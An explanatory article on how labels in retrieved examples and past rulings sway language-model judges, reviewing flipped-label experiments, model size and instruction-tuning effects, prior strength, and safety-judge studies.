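# How labels in retrieved examples sway language-model judges

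## What are retrieved examples and labels, and how does an AI judge use them?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is in a text. Most people know these models as chatbots, but developers also use them as graders. The grader receives a piece of work, written criteria and an instruction to return a verdict. The same text can also include earlier cases with their recorded verdicts. Those verdicts might help the grader apply vague criteria consistently, but they might also lead it to an answer the criteria don't support.

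### Learning from examples in the prompt

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. To teach a trained model a new task, developers used to rely on fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explored an alternative with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They put the examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it produces anything. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, about as many as GPT-3's prompt could hold. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt.

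*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) includes a small example. The prompt contains two film reviews, "Subpar acting" followed by the word Negative and "Beautiful film" followed by Positive. A third review, "Amazing.", is followed by a blank. The model computes how probable "Positive" and "Negative" are as the next word and answers with the likelier one. Each worked example is called a demonstration and consists of an input (the review) and a label (the answer attached to it).

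In symbols, with k demonstrations and a set C of possible answers, the model's answer to a new input x is

answer = the y in C that maximises P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

The model conditions its answer on the labels y₁ to yₖ as well as the inputs, so changing a label can change the answer even when x stays the same. Whether it does has to be tested, because the model also has a prior, which is the answer its training favours before it sees any examples. For instance, "Amazing." sounds positive with or without examples.

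Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns something new from its demonstrations or just recognises a task it saw in training. If it only recognises a familiar task, a few wrong labels should do little harm, but if it infers a rule from the examples, wrong labels should lead it to a wrong rule.

### Judges and feedback models

A judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on a case or on another model's output. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the thing to evaluate, C is the context the designer combines with it, P is the language model and E is the evaluation. C includes instructions, criteria and demonstrations, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The model is not guaranteed to give a rule priority over an example.

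*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to use a language model as a judge. The model can compare two answers and pick the better one, or score a single answer, and in either case the designer may supply a reference solution. In their experiments, GPT-4's judgments matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

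Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the judge example judgments. GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever answer came first, and on pairs of very similar answers it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65.0% of the time. That figure rose to 77.5% when the prompt included three worked judgments (one where the first answer wins, one where the second does, and one tie). But they cautioned that a consistent judge may not be accurate, and they were unsure whether the examples introduced new biases. They kept the version without examples as their default, partly because the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the purpose of such examples as calibrating the judge towards a desired decision style, an influence that is both the hoped-for benefit and a reason for concern.

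When a judge's verdicts go on to train another model, the judge is a feedback model. The best-known design comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without paying people to label harmful outputs, so they wrote 16 principles and had a language model do the labelling. The comparison step runs like this:

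1. The assistant produces two responses to the same prompt, often one that tries to provoke something harmful.
2. The software draws one of the 16 principles at random. One of them asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The feedback model receives the conversation, the principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the text breaks off where the answer should come.
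4. The software takes the probabilities that the model assigns to (A) and (B) and rescales them to add up to one. If they were 0.30 and 0.10, say, the recorded preference would be 0.75 for A.
5. That preference becomes one item of training data for a preference model, a separate model that learns to score any response, and the assistant then trains to earn high scores.

Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, so any consistent bias in the feedback model's verdicts carries over into the training data. In a variant, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited those probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

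This design included demonstrations from the start. Bai and colleagues placed a set of worked comparisons before each new comparison, and each example had its own randomly drawn principle. They wrote the examples in advance rather than retrieving cases similar to the new pair. A feedback model given retrieved past rulings is an extension of their method, and evidence about how it would behave has to come mostly from judges doing other tasks.

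### Why and how a designer would retrieve past rulings

The case for retrieval starts with the ambiguity of short principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm". A model could apply this rule only to physical harm, or also to emotional and reputational harm, and might switch unpredictably between the two readings. Other principles in use ask for the response that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable", which gives a model very little guidance. Human courts have the same problem. Common-law systems, such as that of the United States, limit it partly through *stare decisis*, the doctrine that a court should follow earlier rulings. An earlier ruling narrows the range of readings that a later judge can reasonably adopt.

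He and colleagues propose rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the model which method of interpretation to use. The analogy also suggests giving the model a stock of past cases, which they don't propose but designers of decision systems have tried. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for refund and claim requests in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. The model receives a written policy, a new request and three similar past cases, each a short sheet of facts with its recorded decision on the last line. The policy has the authority, and the past cases help the model apply it consistently. Yao and colleagues also cite Chen and Zhang (2025), who decided cases from retrieved past decisions and found that in most of the communities they studied, the precedents matched the correct outcomes better than high-level rules did.

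A past ruling, then, is an earlier case stored with its verdict, and a ruling store is the collection it comes from. A store may hold thousands of rulings and a prompt has room for a few, so something has to choose. The older technique is keyword search, which ranks past cases by the words they share with the new one and usually gives rare words more weight. It is cheap and easy to inspect, but a search for "refund" will miss a case that speaks only of getting money back. The alternative uses embeddings. A separate model turns every case into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software does the same for the new case and measures the angle:

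similarity(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software then copies the k most similar cases into the prompt, along with their labels.

In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared five randomly chosen demonstrations with the five nearest by cosine similarity, on nine text-classification datasets and four models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The nearest examples made the models noticeably better at telling the classes apart. This seems to be because similar inputs tend to have the same correct label, and the models tended to repeat the label of the similar examples. When Long and colleagues restricted the examples to the wrong classes, the models did worse with the nearest ones than with ones picked at random. The models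 are old and the tasks simple, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to a judge in 2026. But the mechanism is still relevant, because a search that is good at finding similar past rulings can easily put several with the same verdict next to a new case.

### A principle, a new case and three past rulings

The principle in the invented example below is deliberately vague. It requires honesty about uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether an admission in the last line is enough.

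| Part | Content | Stored label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Approve a reply only if it is honest about how sure it can be. | – | – |
| Past ruling 1: facts | A user asks if a used boat is worth 9,000 dollars. The reply calls the price fair and admits in its last line that it has not seen the boat. | DENY | APPROVE |
| Past ruling 2: facts | A user asks if a flat is worth its rent. The reply calls it a good deal and admits in its last line that it does not know the street. | DENY | APPROVE |
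| Past ruling 3: facts | A user asks if an old guitar is worth 800 dollars. The reply opens by admitting that it cannot judge the guitar's condition, then gives a range. | APPROVE | DENY |
| New case | A user asks if a used car is worth 6,000 dollars. The reply calls the price fair and admits in its last line that it has not seen the car. | judge decides | judge decides |

A flipped-label test runs the judge once with the stored labels and once with the labels flipped, keeping the same wording for the principle, the facts of all three past cases and the new case. A judge that decided from the principle alone would give the same verdict on the car reply both times. If the verdict changes, the cause is either the labels or chance. Because a judge may answer differently on repeated tries, a serious test repeats each condition.

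Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, used the test on classification tasks with known answers. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels but left the answer key unchanged. When every label is flipped and there are only two possible answers, a model that sticks to its prior still scores above 50%, while one that follows the flipped labels scores below 50%. They found that the effect of flipping labels depended on model size.

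Borderline cases often have no agreed answer, so Yao and colleagues measured approval rates instead. They labeled all three past cases DENY, then all three APPROVE. The label effect is the change in the approval rate, in percentage points.

### What a label can convey

A judge can take three different things from the labels in that table, and a flip does not treat them alike.

One thing a judge gets from past rulings is the set of allowed answers. The rulings show that a verdict is one of two words in capitals, not "7 out of 10" or "mostly fine". Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, isolated this effect by replacing the real labels with random English words. Models that predicted the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower than they did with real labels paired at random. Long and colleagues found that much of the benefit of random demonstrations came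 from models keeping to the expected answers and format, and that the benefit nearly vanished when the instructions already listed the permitted labels. A judge's instructions usually do list them, so this is probably the least important thing that past rulings provide. Flipping the labels doesn't change the set of allowed answers, since both words still appear.

Labels also show how common each answer is. Two of the three stored rulings are denials, and a judge could start to favour DENY because of that balance, without using the facts. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured whichever answer appeared most often in its prompt.

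A designer wants the examples to convey the input-label mapping, the rule that links kinds of input to kinds of answer. In the stored rulings, a late admission is labeled DENY and an early one APPROVE. This mapping is the only part of the examples that resembles legal precedent, because it fills in what the principle left open.

A flip usually changes both the balance and the mapping. In the example, it turns two denials and one approval into two approvals and one denial, and it also reverses the rule. An experimenter could change only the mapping by swapping the labels of rulings 1 and 3, which keeps the count at two denials. Marking all three cases APPROVE, as in the label-effect measurement, makes every label an approval and also attaches approval to facts very similar to those of the new case. A judge that copies the most common label and a judge that reasons from similar cases would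 both approve more often. To tell these judges apart, an experimenter has to put the same three labels on past cases that resemble the new one less, and measure how much of the effect remains.

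## Do small models ignore flipped labels while larger ones follow them?

In a family of models that researchers tested in 2026, the larger ones followed flipped labels further, but the labels also had a clear effect on small models, even one with only 0.6 billion parameters (roughly, weights). These results only partly support the belief that small models ignore flipped labels and large ones follow them, which comes from two papers published in 2022 and 2023. Training can also change how far a model of a given size follows the labels.

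### Random labels in 2022

Min and colleagues gave each model 16 demonstrations, first with the correct labels and then with labels drawn at random from the permitted answers. They used 26 datasets and six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They ran each model in two ways and so report 12 models. The direct method computes how probable each label is given the text, and the channel method computes how probable the text is given each label. Random labels lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

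The experiment can't show that the models ignored the labels, because random labels contain no rule to follow. If there are two possible answers, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, and the wrong ones don't point consistently to anything else. A model would keep its score if it ignored the labels, or if it used them, found no pattern and fell back on its prior.

Some of the models also scored too low to drop much. With the direct method, GPT-2 Large and two models of 6 and 6.7 billion parameters were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so Min and colleagues gave those results less weight. The averages also hide some large effects. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news.

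Min and colleagues came closer to a flipped-label test when they made every label wrong. GPT-J's classification performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples. Another model, MetaICL, kept 92% of the benefit of correctly labeled examples in classification and all of it in multiple choice. Consistently wrong labels therefore did little harm to some models, but Min and colleagues cautioned that Kim and colleagues (2022) had found that negated labels substantially lowered classification performance.

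MetaICL is GPT-2 Large with extra training on how to learn from demonstrations, so the two models have the same number of parameters. Surprisingly, this training seems to have made the model less attentive to labels, since random labels lowered MetaICL's performance by less than one point. Min and colleagues suspected that the training had taught it to rely on easier cues, such as the format of the examples. Training was therefore already part of the explanation before anyone had made a strong claim about model size.

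### Flipped labels in 2023

The strong claim came from Wei and colleagues, whose flipped-label test the previous section introduced. They ran it on three families of models from OpenAI (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex) and two from Google (PaLM and Flan-PaLM). Their seven tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and deciding whether two questions were duplicates. They left one task out of the flipped-label test because it sorts questions into six types, so its labels have no obvious opposites. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class, or 32 in total for a task with two answers, and they scored each model on 100 test items per task.

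The answer key stays correct in this test, so a low score is a sign that the model is following the flipped labels. Flipping half of the example labels makes them equivalent to random ones, and flipping more than half increasingly teaches the opposite rule. Suppose a model scores 80% with correct labels. When all the labels are flipped, it will score 20% if it reverses every answer, because it will get right only the questions it used to miss, and it will stay at 80% if it ignores the flips. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the labels have moved the model far from its prior without replacing it.

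With every label flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. (The blog summary attributes a fall of that size to code-davinci-002.) Following the flipped labels perfectly would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model made most of the possible drop. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 models fell only to guessing level, and the smaller models in most families stayed fairly flat, often not dropping below 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale.

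The drops in the largest models are too big to be noise. With 100 items per task, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points on a single task, and less on an average over six. But the evidence that size *causes* the difference is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The largest GPT-3 model has nearly three times as many parameters as the middle PaLM model, and it failed to follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by counting every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved like small models. That reasoning is circular, since it uses the models' behaviour to decide which size group they belong to and then explains the behaviour by size.

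Comparing across these families has other problems. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues had to assume that the models were in increasing order of size. Even with *correct* labels, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on two of the tasks, so it had no above-chance accuracy for flipped labels to reverse. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) shared the same training data and procedure.

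The pattern did not hold on one task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Flipped labels lowered accuracy on it in every model family and at every size. Wei and colleagues could not explain why models followed flipped labels more easily on this task, and neither can I, but the result counts against a rule that small models *cannot* follow them.

### Labels with no meaning

Flipped labels contradict the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative", so a model that fails the test may not have learned the rule in the examples, or may have learned it and still favoured those meanings. To separate these explanations, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, using "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones. A model can't get these right from prior knowledge, because nothing in its training connects "foo" with a bad film.

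Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones after this change. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and did well only at 540 billion. This supports the claim about size, at least for hard tasks. Results differed on easier tasks. On film reviews, even the smallest InstructGPT model scored 80% with meaningless labels, and the next two scored 91% and 94%, so these models were using the labels.

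The third of those models, text-curie-001, did 74 points worse at following flipped labels than at following meaningless ones on the same film reviews. It could learn a rule from the examples, but it couldn't follow one that contradicted the labels' usual meanings. A judge's verdicts are also meaningful words, so the flipped-label result is probably closer to what happens when a judge sees a wrong past ruling.

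Wei and colleagues also tried a task without language, in which the model saw example lists of numbers and had to work out which side of a boundary a new list fell on. The largest Codex model beat the smaller ones, but the three PaLM models performed about equally. They took this to mean that size alone doesn't necessarily give a model this ability.

### Training can weaken or restore label-following

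Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so comparing the two at the same size isolates the effect of that training.

With meaningless labels, the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM generally did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. With flipped labels, it followed the examples less than PaLM did at every size and on every dataset tested. When all the labels were flipped, no Flan-PaLM model, not even the one with 540 billion parameters, scored below random guessing on average. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn a rule from examples, but strengthens its reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels even more.

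This complicates the simple story, since the models people use as judges have usually had some such training. A large judge might be fairly resistant to wrong labels if Flan-PaLM is typical, but it may not be. One of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were also trained to follow instructions, had the steepest fall in the experiment. Wei and colleagues avoided comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell what else differed between the two families. The safest reading is that a model's resistance to wrong labels depends on the details of its training.

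*Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up by an overlapping team. They trained Flan-PaLM models further on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. During this training, a model can't work out the task from the instructions or the label names, so it has to use the examples.

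They then tested the models on six datasets not used in training, with four examples per class and flipped labels. This time they flipped the answer key as well, so a high score means the model followed the flipped labels. Before symbol tuning, the models scored well below chance, which means they stuck to the labels' ordinary meanings. The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels, but afterwards scores rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model.

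"Restored" is a fair word for this result, though the symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels only about as well as the original PaLM models or somewhat better. Their average was still not significantly above guessing, as they clearly followed the flipped labels on some datasets but not on others. The smallest model also lost 6.3 points on ordinary tasks where the prompt contained both instructions and meaningful labels. Still, following changed by around 30 points in before-and-after comparisons that each kept the model's size fixed.

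### Small open models in 2025

These results come from models that are now several generations old. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. He used eight classification tasks and up to eight examples per prompt, and concluded that small models cannot override the meaning of a label. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task.

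That zero follows from the definition. Krishna Kumar counts an override only when the model's answer equals the true label and also equals the inverted label:

override rate = P(answer = true label *and* answer = inverted label)

In a task with two answers, inverting POS gives NEG, and no single answer can be both. The same holds for his tasks with three or four answers, because he shifts every label to a different one. A model would score zero whether it followed the inverted examples perfectly or ignored them completely, so the rate can't support either view.

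His other measurements are much more informative. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given eight examples with inverted labels, 51.6% of its answers matched the inverted label on IMDB and 52.6% did on SST-2, both sets of film reviews. With correctly labelled examples, the same model was right 93.7% of the time on IMDB and 92.5% on SST-2. If the labels had no effect, only about 6% to 8% of its answers should have matched the inverted ones. The inverted labels therefore changed many answers but didn't fully reverse them.

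This is better described as confusion than indifference, and a task with four answers gives some direct support for that. When Krishna Kumar asked the model to sort news articles by topic and shifted every example label to the next topic, 43.9% of answers matched the true topic, 20.8% matched the shifted one, and about 35% matched neither. Two-answer tasks can't reveal this kind of error, because every valid answer matches either the true label or the flipped one.

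The number of examples also matters when comparing these results with the older work. Wei and colleagues used 32 examples on such tasks, while this experiment stopped at eight. On SST-2, the Llama model's accuracy was 86.6% with one inverted example, 76.4% with two, 68.6% with four and 47.4% with eight. Accuracy was still falling at that point, so these figures don't show where it would have levelled off.

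Krishna Kumar's full results also let us compare different sizes of Gemma 3, and one Llama model before and after instruction tuning. Each cell below gives accuracy with eight correctly labelled examples, then with eight whose labels were inverted. A larger fall in accuracy means the labels had more influence.

| Model | SST-2 (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | ETHOS (hate speech) |
|---|---|---|---|
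| Gemma 3, 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 → 66.9 | 83.2 → 59.2 | 73.0 → 35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 → 81.6 | 92.2 → 81.1 | 69.1 → 57.3 |
| Gemma 3, 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 → 63.0 | 95.0 → 57.4 | 75.1 → 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, base | 91.9 → 37.4 | 92.2 → 41.1 | 75.2 → 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 → 47.4 | 93.7 → 48.4 | 66.8 → 53.7 |

There's no steady trend with size among the Gemma models. Flipped labels affected the middle one least on all three tasks and the smallest one most on hate speech, where its accuracy fell well below 50%. The Llama results look more like the old PaLM result. The base version (the model before instruction tuning) followed the flipped labels on most items in all three tasks, and the tuned version followed them less. So at least one modern small model could override the ordinary meaning of its labels with only eight examples,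 which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found something similar in even smaller models. They tested seven models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, including several that don't use the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They repeated the test by Min and colleagues with different shares of correct labels, and performance varied significantly with that share. When only a quarter or none of the labels were correct, adding more examples made the models worse.

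They then flipped the labels consistently in both the examples and the answer key, on 16 datasets that involve understanding a passage. All seven models did better with the flipped examples than with no examples. This is good evidence that the models used the labels, but it doesn't show that they mostly followed them. Without examples, a model would tend to give the ordinary answer, which the flipped key marks as wrong. Its score therefore starts low, and flipped examples can raise it a lot without bringing it to 50%.

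### Four sizes of one family in 2026

Gao and Gao (2026) made a cleaner comparison of sizes in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They tested four Qwen3 base models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 12 labelled sentences and a new one to classify. The tasks were easy, such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. They ran each prompt with ordinary labels ("animal" and "food"), with those two labels swapped, and with arbitrary labels.

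Instead of counting right answers, they measured how strongly a model preferred one label over the other. Their margin is

margin = log P(label the examples call for) − log P(the other label)

Margins are measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a margin of 1 means the model gives the first label about 2.7 times the probability of the second. When the labels are flipped, a positive margin means the model follows the examples, and a negative margin means it follows the words' ordinary meaning.

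Measuring both versions of each prompt lets one split the margin into two parts. Call the pull of the examples R and the pull of the words' meaning P. With ordinary labels they work together, and with exchanged labels they oppose each other:

ordinary margin = R + P
exchanged margin = R − P

Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives R, and half the difference gives P.

| Average, in nats | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
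|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin with ordinary labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin with exchanged labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| R, pull of the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| P, pull of the words' meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |

The second row shows the old size effect. With exchanged labels, the smallest model was evenly balanced, while the largest gave the label that the examples called for almost three times the probability of the other. The labels still influenced the smallest model. If it had ignored them, R would have been zero and the margin with exchanged labels would have been about −1.1. Instead, the effects of the examples and of the words' meaning were about equal and cancelled out. Such a model would probably score near 50% in an accuracy test, and it would be easy to report, wrongly, that it couldn't follow the labels.

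Larger models had stronger priors and were also more influenced by the examples. The examples' influence grew faster with size, which Gao and Gao link to parts of the network that suppress the words' ordinary meaning.

They also tested the instruction-tuned version of the model with 4 billion parameters. Tuning made both pulls about two and a half times as strong, raising R to 7.30 and P to 6.75, but the ratio of P to R rose only from 0.88 to 0.92. The Flan-PaLM results would lead one to expect a much larger shift. However, this test covered one model and one tuning recipe, on short sentences with clear answers, and the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison is far smaller than the models developers would choose for a difficult grading job. For those larger models, the refund and claim experiments by Yao and colleagues are a more direct guide than extrapolating from size.

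## What decides whether a label or the model's own view wins?

Gao and Gao attribute a model's answer to two influences, the examples and what the model already favours. On this account, a label wins when it influences the answer more than the model's prior on that case does. A judge may be nearly certain about one request and undecided about the next, so the same three past rulings could settle the second case and have no effect on the first. A 2026 study of safety judges supports this fairly well for background information but offers less evidence about labels.

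### Recognising a task and learning a new rule

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two things a model can do with demonstrations. Task recognition means working out which familiar task the examples belong to, then answering from the prior. Task learning means picking up an input-label mapping that the model did not get from training. A model that only recognises the task uses the inputs and the labels, but not the information about which label belongs to which input:

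P(y | x, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = P(y | x, all the xᵢ, all the yᵢ)

A model can identify the task from film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative", even if every label is wrong.

Under this definition, a judge that only recognises the task should give the same verdict on the car if the invented boat and guitar rulings swap labels, because the swap changes only which label goes with which ruling. But the same judge might approve more often if all three rulings were labelled APPROVE, so a change in verdicts under that test isn't enough to show task learning.

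Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers used the score with random labels to measure recognition, because random labels leave no mapping to learn. To measure learning, they removed the task description and used numbers as labels. The numbers still had some meaning for the models ("0" leaned negative), so the researchers drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt.

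Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer, and the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Scores with number labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the ordinary correct labels, while small models gained almost nothing from extra examples. Scores also rose less steeply on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

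Recognition seems to be available at every model size, while learning grows with size. The experiments don't separate the two perfectly, though. A large model that learns from random labels is learning noise, which could keep its score low even if its recognition had improved. Pan and colleagues also concede that a model might do well with number labels by matching the pattern to a concept it already had, which would be a sophisticated kind of recognition.

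*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did at learning from prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that two models of the same size can treat labels quite differently.

### A theory of why larger models are easier to disturb

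Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to derive the size effect mathematically in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* They studied two artificial networks simple enough to solve exactly.

In the first setting, each input is a list of numbers and its label is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ from task to task, and the network has to infer them from the examples in the prompt. The network has one layer of attention, the operation by which a transformer relates different parts of its input. Shi and colleagues measure the network's size by r, the number of independent directions in the input that it can use (the rank of a weight matrix). They prove that the best network of size r keeps the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest.

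Now suppose the correct rule depends only on directions that the small network already covers. A larger network, of size r′, then does worse by approximately

extra error ≈ ((r′ − r) / M) × (V + σ²)

Here M is the number of examples in the prompt, V is the variance of the correct labels and σ² is the variance of random noise added to them. With 16 examples, eight extra directions and V = 1, the extra error is 0.5 with clean labels and 1.0 when σ² is also 1. The extra directions contain no information about the answer, but a small set of examples will show accidental correlations along them, and these correlations affect the larger network's prediction. The larger network's coverage of the extra directions would help if the rule did depend on them.

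The second setting replaces the weighted sum with a yes-or-no question. Each input has a set of hidden features, each present or absent, and the label depends on whether two particular features match. Network size is now the number of attention heads, units that can each pick up a different pattern. Most of the training tasks involve a small group of important features. The best small network has heads only for those features, while the best large network also has heads for the rest. With two important features out of eight, the small network has four heads and the large one has eight, and the average squared size of the noise that gets into the small network is half that of the large one.

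Shi and colleagues then ran flipped-label tests on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using five language tasks and 16 examples per prompt. As the share of flipped labels rose, accuracy fell more in the larger models, while in the smaller ones it stayed fairly steady and seldom dropped below chance. This held for base and chat versions. They also inserted an irrelevant sentence next to a film review. In the final layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, attention linked the label mainly to the review, but in the 70-billion version it linked the label to both the review and the irrelevant sentence. This fits the theory, although the comparison covers only two models.

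The theory's scope is limited. Shi and colleagues point out that the gap between small and large networks appears only when both the training data and the prompt contain noise. More seriously for the present question, the theory deals with random errors, whereas flipped labels are consistently wrong. In the weighted-sum setting, reversing every label exactly reverses the prediction, whatever the network's size. In the matching-features setting, the formulas for the best networks give the same answer whether every label is flipped or none is, again at every size. Neither setting reproduces the size effect that Wei and colleagues saw with fully flipped labels.

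The weighted-sum network has no prior to override, because any set of weights was as likely in its training tasks as the exact opposite set. The theory therefore plausibly explains why scattered mistakes in a ruling store could disturb a large judge more than a small one, but we can learn little from it about a store whose mistakes all go in the same direction.

### The same push matters most on close calls

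A short calculation shows why the strength of the prior matters so much. If a judge approves a case with probability p, the log-odds of approval are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. Gao and Gao's two pulls add on this kind of scale, so it is natural to treat a past ruling's label as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds or subtracting it. The table illustrates this with an invented amount of 1.

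| Approval rate before the push | After a push of −1 | After a push of +1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| 95% | 87% | 98% | 11 points |
| 99% | 97% | 99.6% | 2 points |

The labels have the same strength in every row, yet the difference shrinks from 46 points to 2. Anyone who compares label effects between two sets of cases therefore needs to know how firm the judge's view was on each set before it saw the labels. A small effect on easy cases doesn't show that the judge gives labels little weight.

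The difference is even larger when the software always takes the likelier verdict instead of sampling. The push then always decides the verdict in the 50% case and never changes it in the 95% case, which would need a push of nearly −3 to reach even odds.

The illustration assumes that a label sways the model equally in every case, which is probably false. A ruling on a nearly identical case may well sway it more than a ruling on a very different one. Yao and colleagues' experiments on borderline requests are a better source for the actual size of the effect.

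If the prior is one term in a sum, then subtracting it should let the mapping in the examples show through. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, did something close to this. For each example in the prompt, they used the remaining examples to estimate which label the model would give it. They averaged those estimates and divided the model's answer probabilities by the average. (Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms.)

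The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. The correction raised GPT-J's average over 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels, and from 0.40 to 0.49 when unrelated symbols replaced the labels. The second gain suggests that the model had learned more of the mapping than its uncorrected answers showed. However, the correction removes a general bias that the prompt creates, not the model's view of the particular new case. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters.

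### Thirteen safety judges

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the prior in much more recent judges. The 13 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 70B and three models built for safety work. Each judge was given a user's request and a written definition of safety, and had to classify the request as safe or unsafe. The definition covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate.

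One dataset, MultilingualPrompts, has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Another, NovelPrompts, has 194 English requests that depend on slang or events from after July 2025, later than most of the judges' training data. Alloula and colleagues added a few sentences to each prompt to explain the unfamiliar term. On NovelPrompts, this raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%, and Cohere's Command A model gained 0.19. On MultilingualPrompts, the explanations didn't consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Explanations written for a different request had little effect on either dataset.

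Within the datasets, judges also changed their verdicts more often when a request contained a word that is rare in large collections of web text. Explanations were generally useful, but no judge changed its verdict after reading the explanation of "learn Chinese," which had recently become an insult for underperforming athletes. The words in that phrase are common, and its ordinary meaning fits the request.

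Word frequency is only a rough proxy for the strength of a prior, because a judge can have a weak prior about whether a request is safe even when the request contains a common word. Even so, the result agrees in direction with the log-odds calculation.

### Written definitions against the judge's own view

Alloula and colleagues next tested whether judges follow the definition they are given. Removing the definition changed average accuracy by at most about 0.02. This is a problem for anyone who checks a judge against human labels, because a judge that ignores the definition can still pass if its own view happens to match the labels.

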